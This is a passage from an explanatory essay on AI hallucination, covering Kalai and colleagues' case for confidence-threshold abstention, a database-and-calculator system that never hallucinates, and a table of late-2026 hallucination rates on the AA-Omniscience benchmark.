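A model can also satisfy "only say true things" by always answering "I don't know", or nearly satisfy it by giving answers so vague that they are almost never wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful answer for which its confidence meets a required threshold. Suppose a model is 60 percent confident that someone was born in 1815, 92 percent confident of the 1810s and 99.9 percent confident of the nineteenth century. It should answer "1815" if the threshold is 50 percent, "the 1810s" if it is 90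 percent and "the nineteenth century" if it is 99 percent. If the person was born in 1815, "only say true things" allows all three answers and gives no reason to prefer the most useful one.

Taken literally, the instruction would also forbid fiction, so a complete specification would have to say which statements it covers.

### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. Their counterexample is the database with a calculator mentioned earlier, which can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8 but otherwise answers "I don't know". This system meets all three requirements because the program checks whether the question is in the database or is a valid calculation, ordinary code enforces the rule, and a tester can run every stored question and a sample of others.

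The example disproves the claim that no system can avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model doesn't have to be very capable to avoid it. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence.

But the system couldn't do most of what people use language models for. It couldn't estimate an unlisted birth year from a person's career or summarise a letter, and it could answer a reworded question only if someone had entered that wording too. Kalai and colleagues cite other researchers' proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

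The guarantee also depends on the database being correct. A test can check that the system states only what is in the database or follows from arithmetic, but not that those statements are true. If the database contains a wrong date, the system can state that date and still pass.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model can abstain when it is uncertain, not that such a system should replace it. Abstaining should work well for a stranger's birthday, where no date stands out. It works less well when the model gives a wrong answer as much support as a right one, because a threshold strict enough to block the error would also block many correct answers. Hallucination is therefore avoidable, but the number of correct answers lost in avoiding it depends on how well a model can distinguish its errors from its knowledge.

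An engineer could instead require that a chatbot state a date of birth only if it matches a record in a chosen database. Software could compare each date with the database before the user sees it. The chatbot could still discuss anything else, but it could not give dates of birth missing from the database. The software would also have to recognise every claim about a date of birth, even one without a number, such as "Lovelace was born in the year of the Battle of Waterloo."

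### Error rates in late 2026

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics to measure both factual knowledge and the recognition of gaps in it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models must answer in their own words and without tools such as web search, so it tests what they can produce from their weights.

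The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, which also include those where, for example, it admits that it doesn't know. The figures come from two Artificial Analysis pages, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for the two GPT models and *All evaluations* for the others.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Hallucination rate | Remainder, mostly abstentions |
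|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% | 45% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% | 96% |

The Chinese news article *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives a rate of 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, perhaps because that figure is for a higher level of reasoning effort.

These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all questions. If a model got 70 of 100 questions right, a hallucination rate of 59 percent would mean about 18 wrong answers, and a rate of 4 percent would mean about one. A model with a low rate can still give unreliable answers. If a small model got only 5 of 100 questions right, a rate of 8 percent would mean seven or eight wrong answers, which is more than it got right.

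Knowing more facts and declining to guess are also separate abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, but it still declines or gets wrong about a fifth of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy but guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. The small LFM3-1.7B guesses much less often, as we would expect if a model can recognise its limits without knowing much.

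Models have improved. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer its difficult questions wrongly than correctly. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the revised test with a net score of 48, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

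Models still get some easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scored 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).
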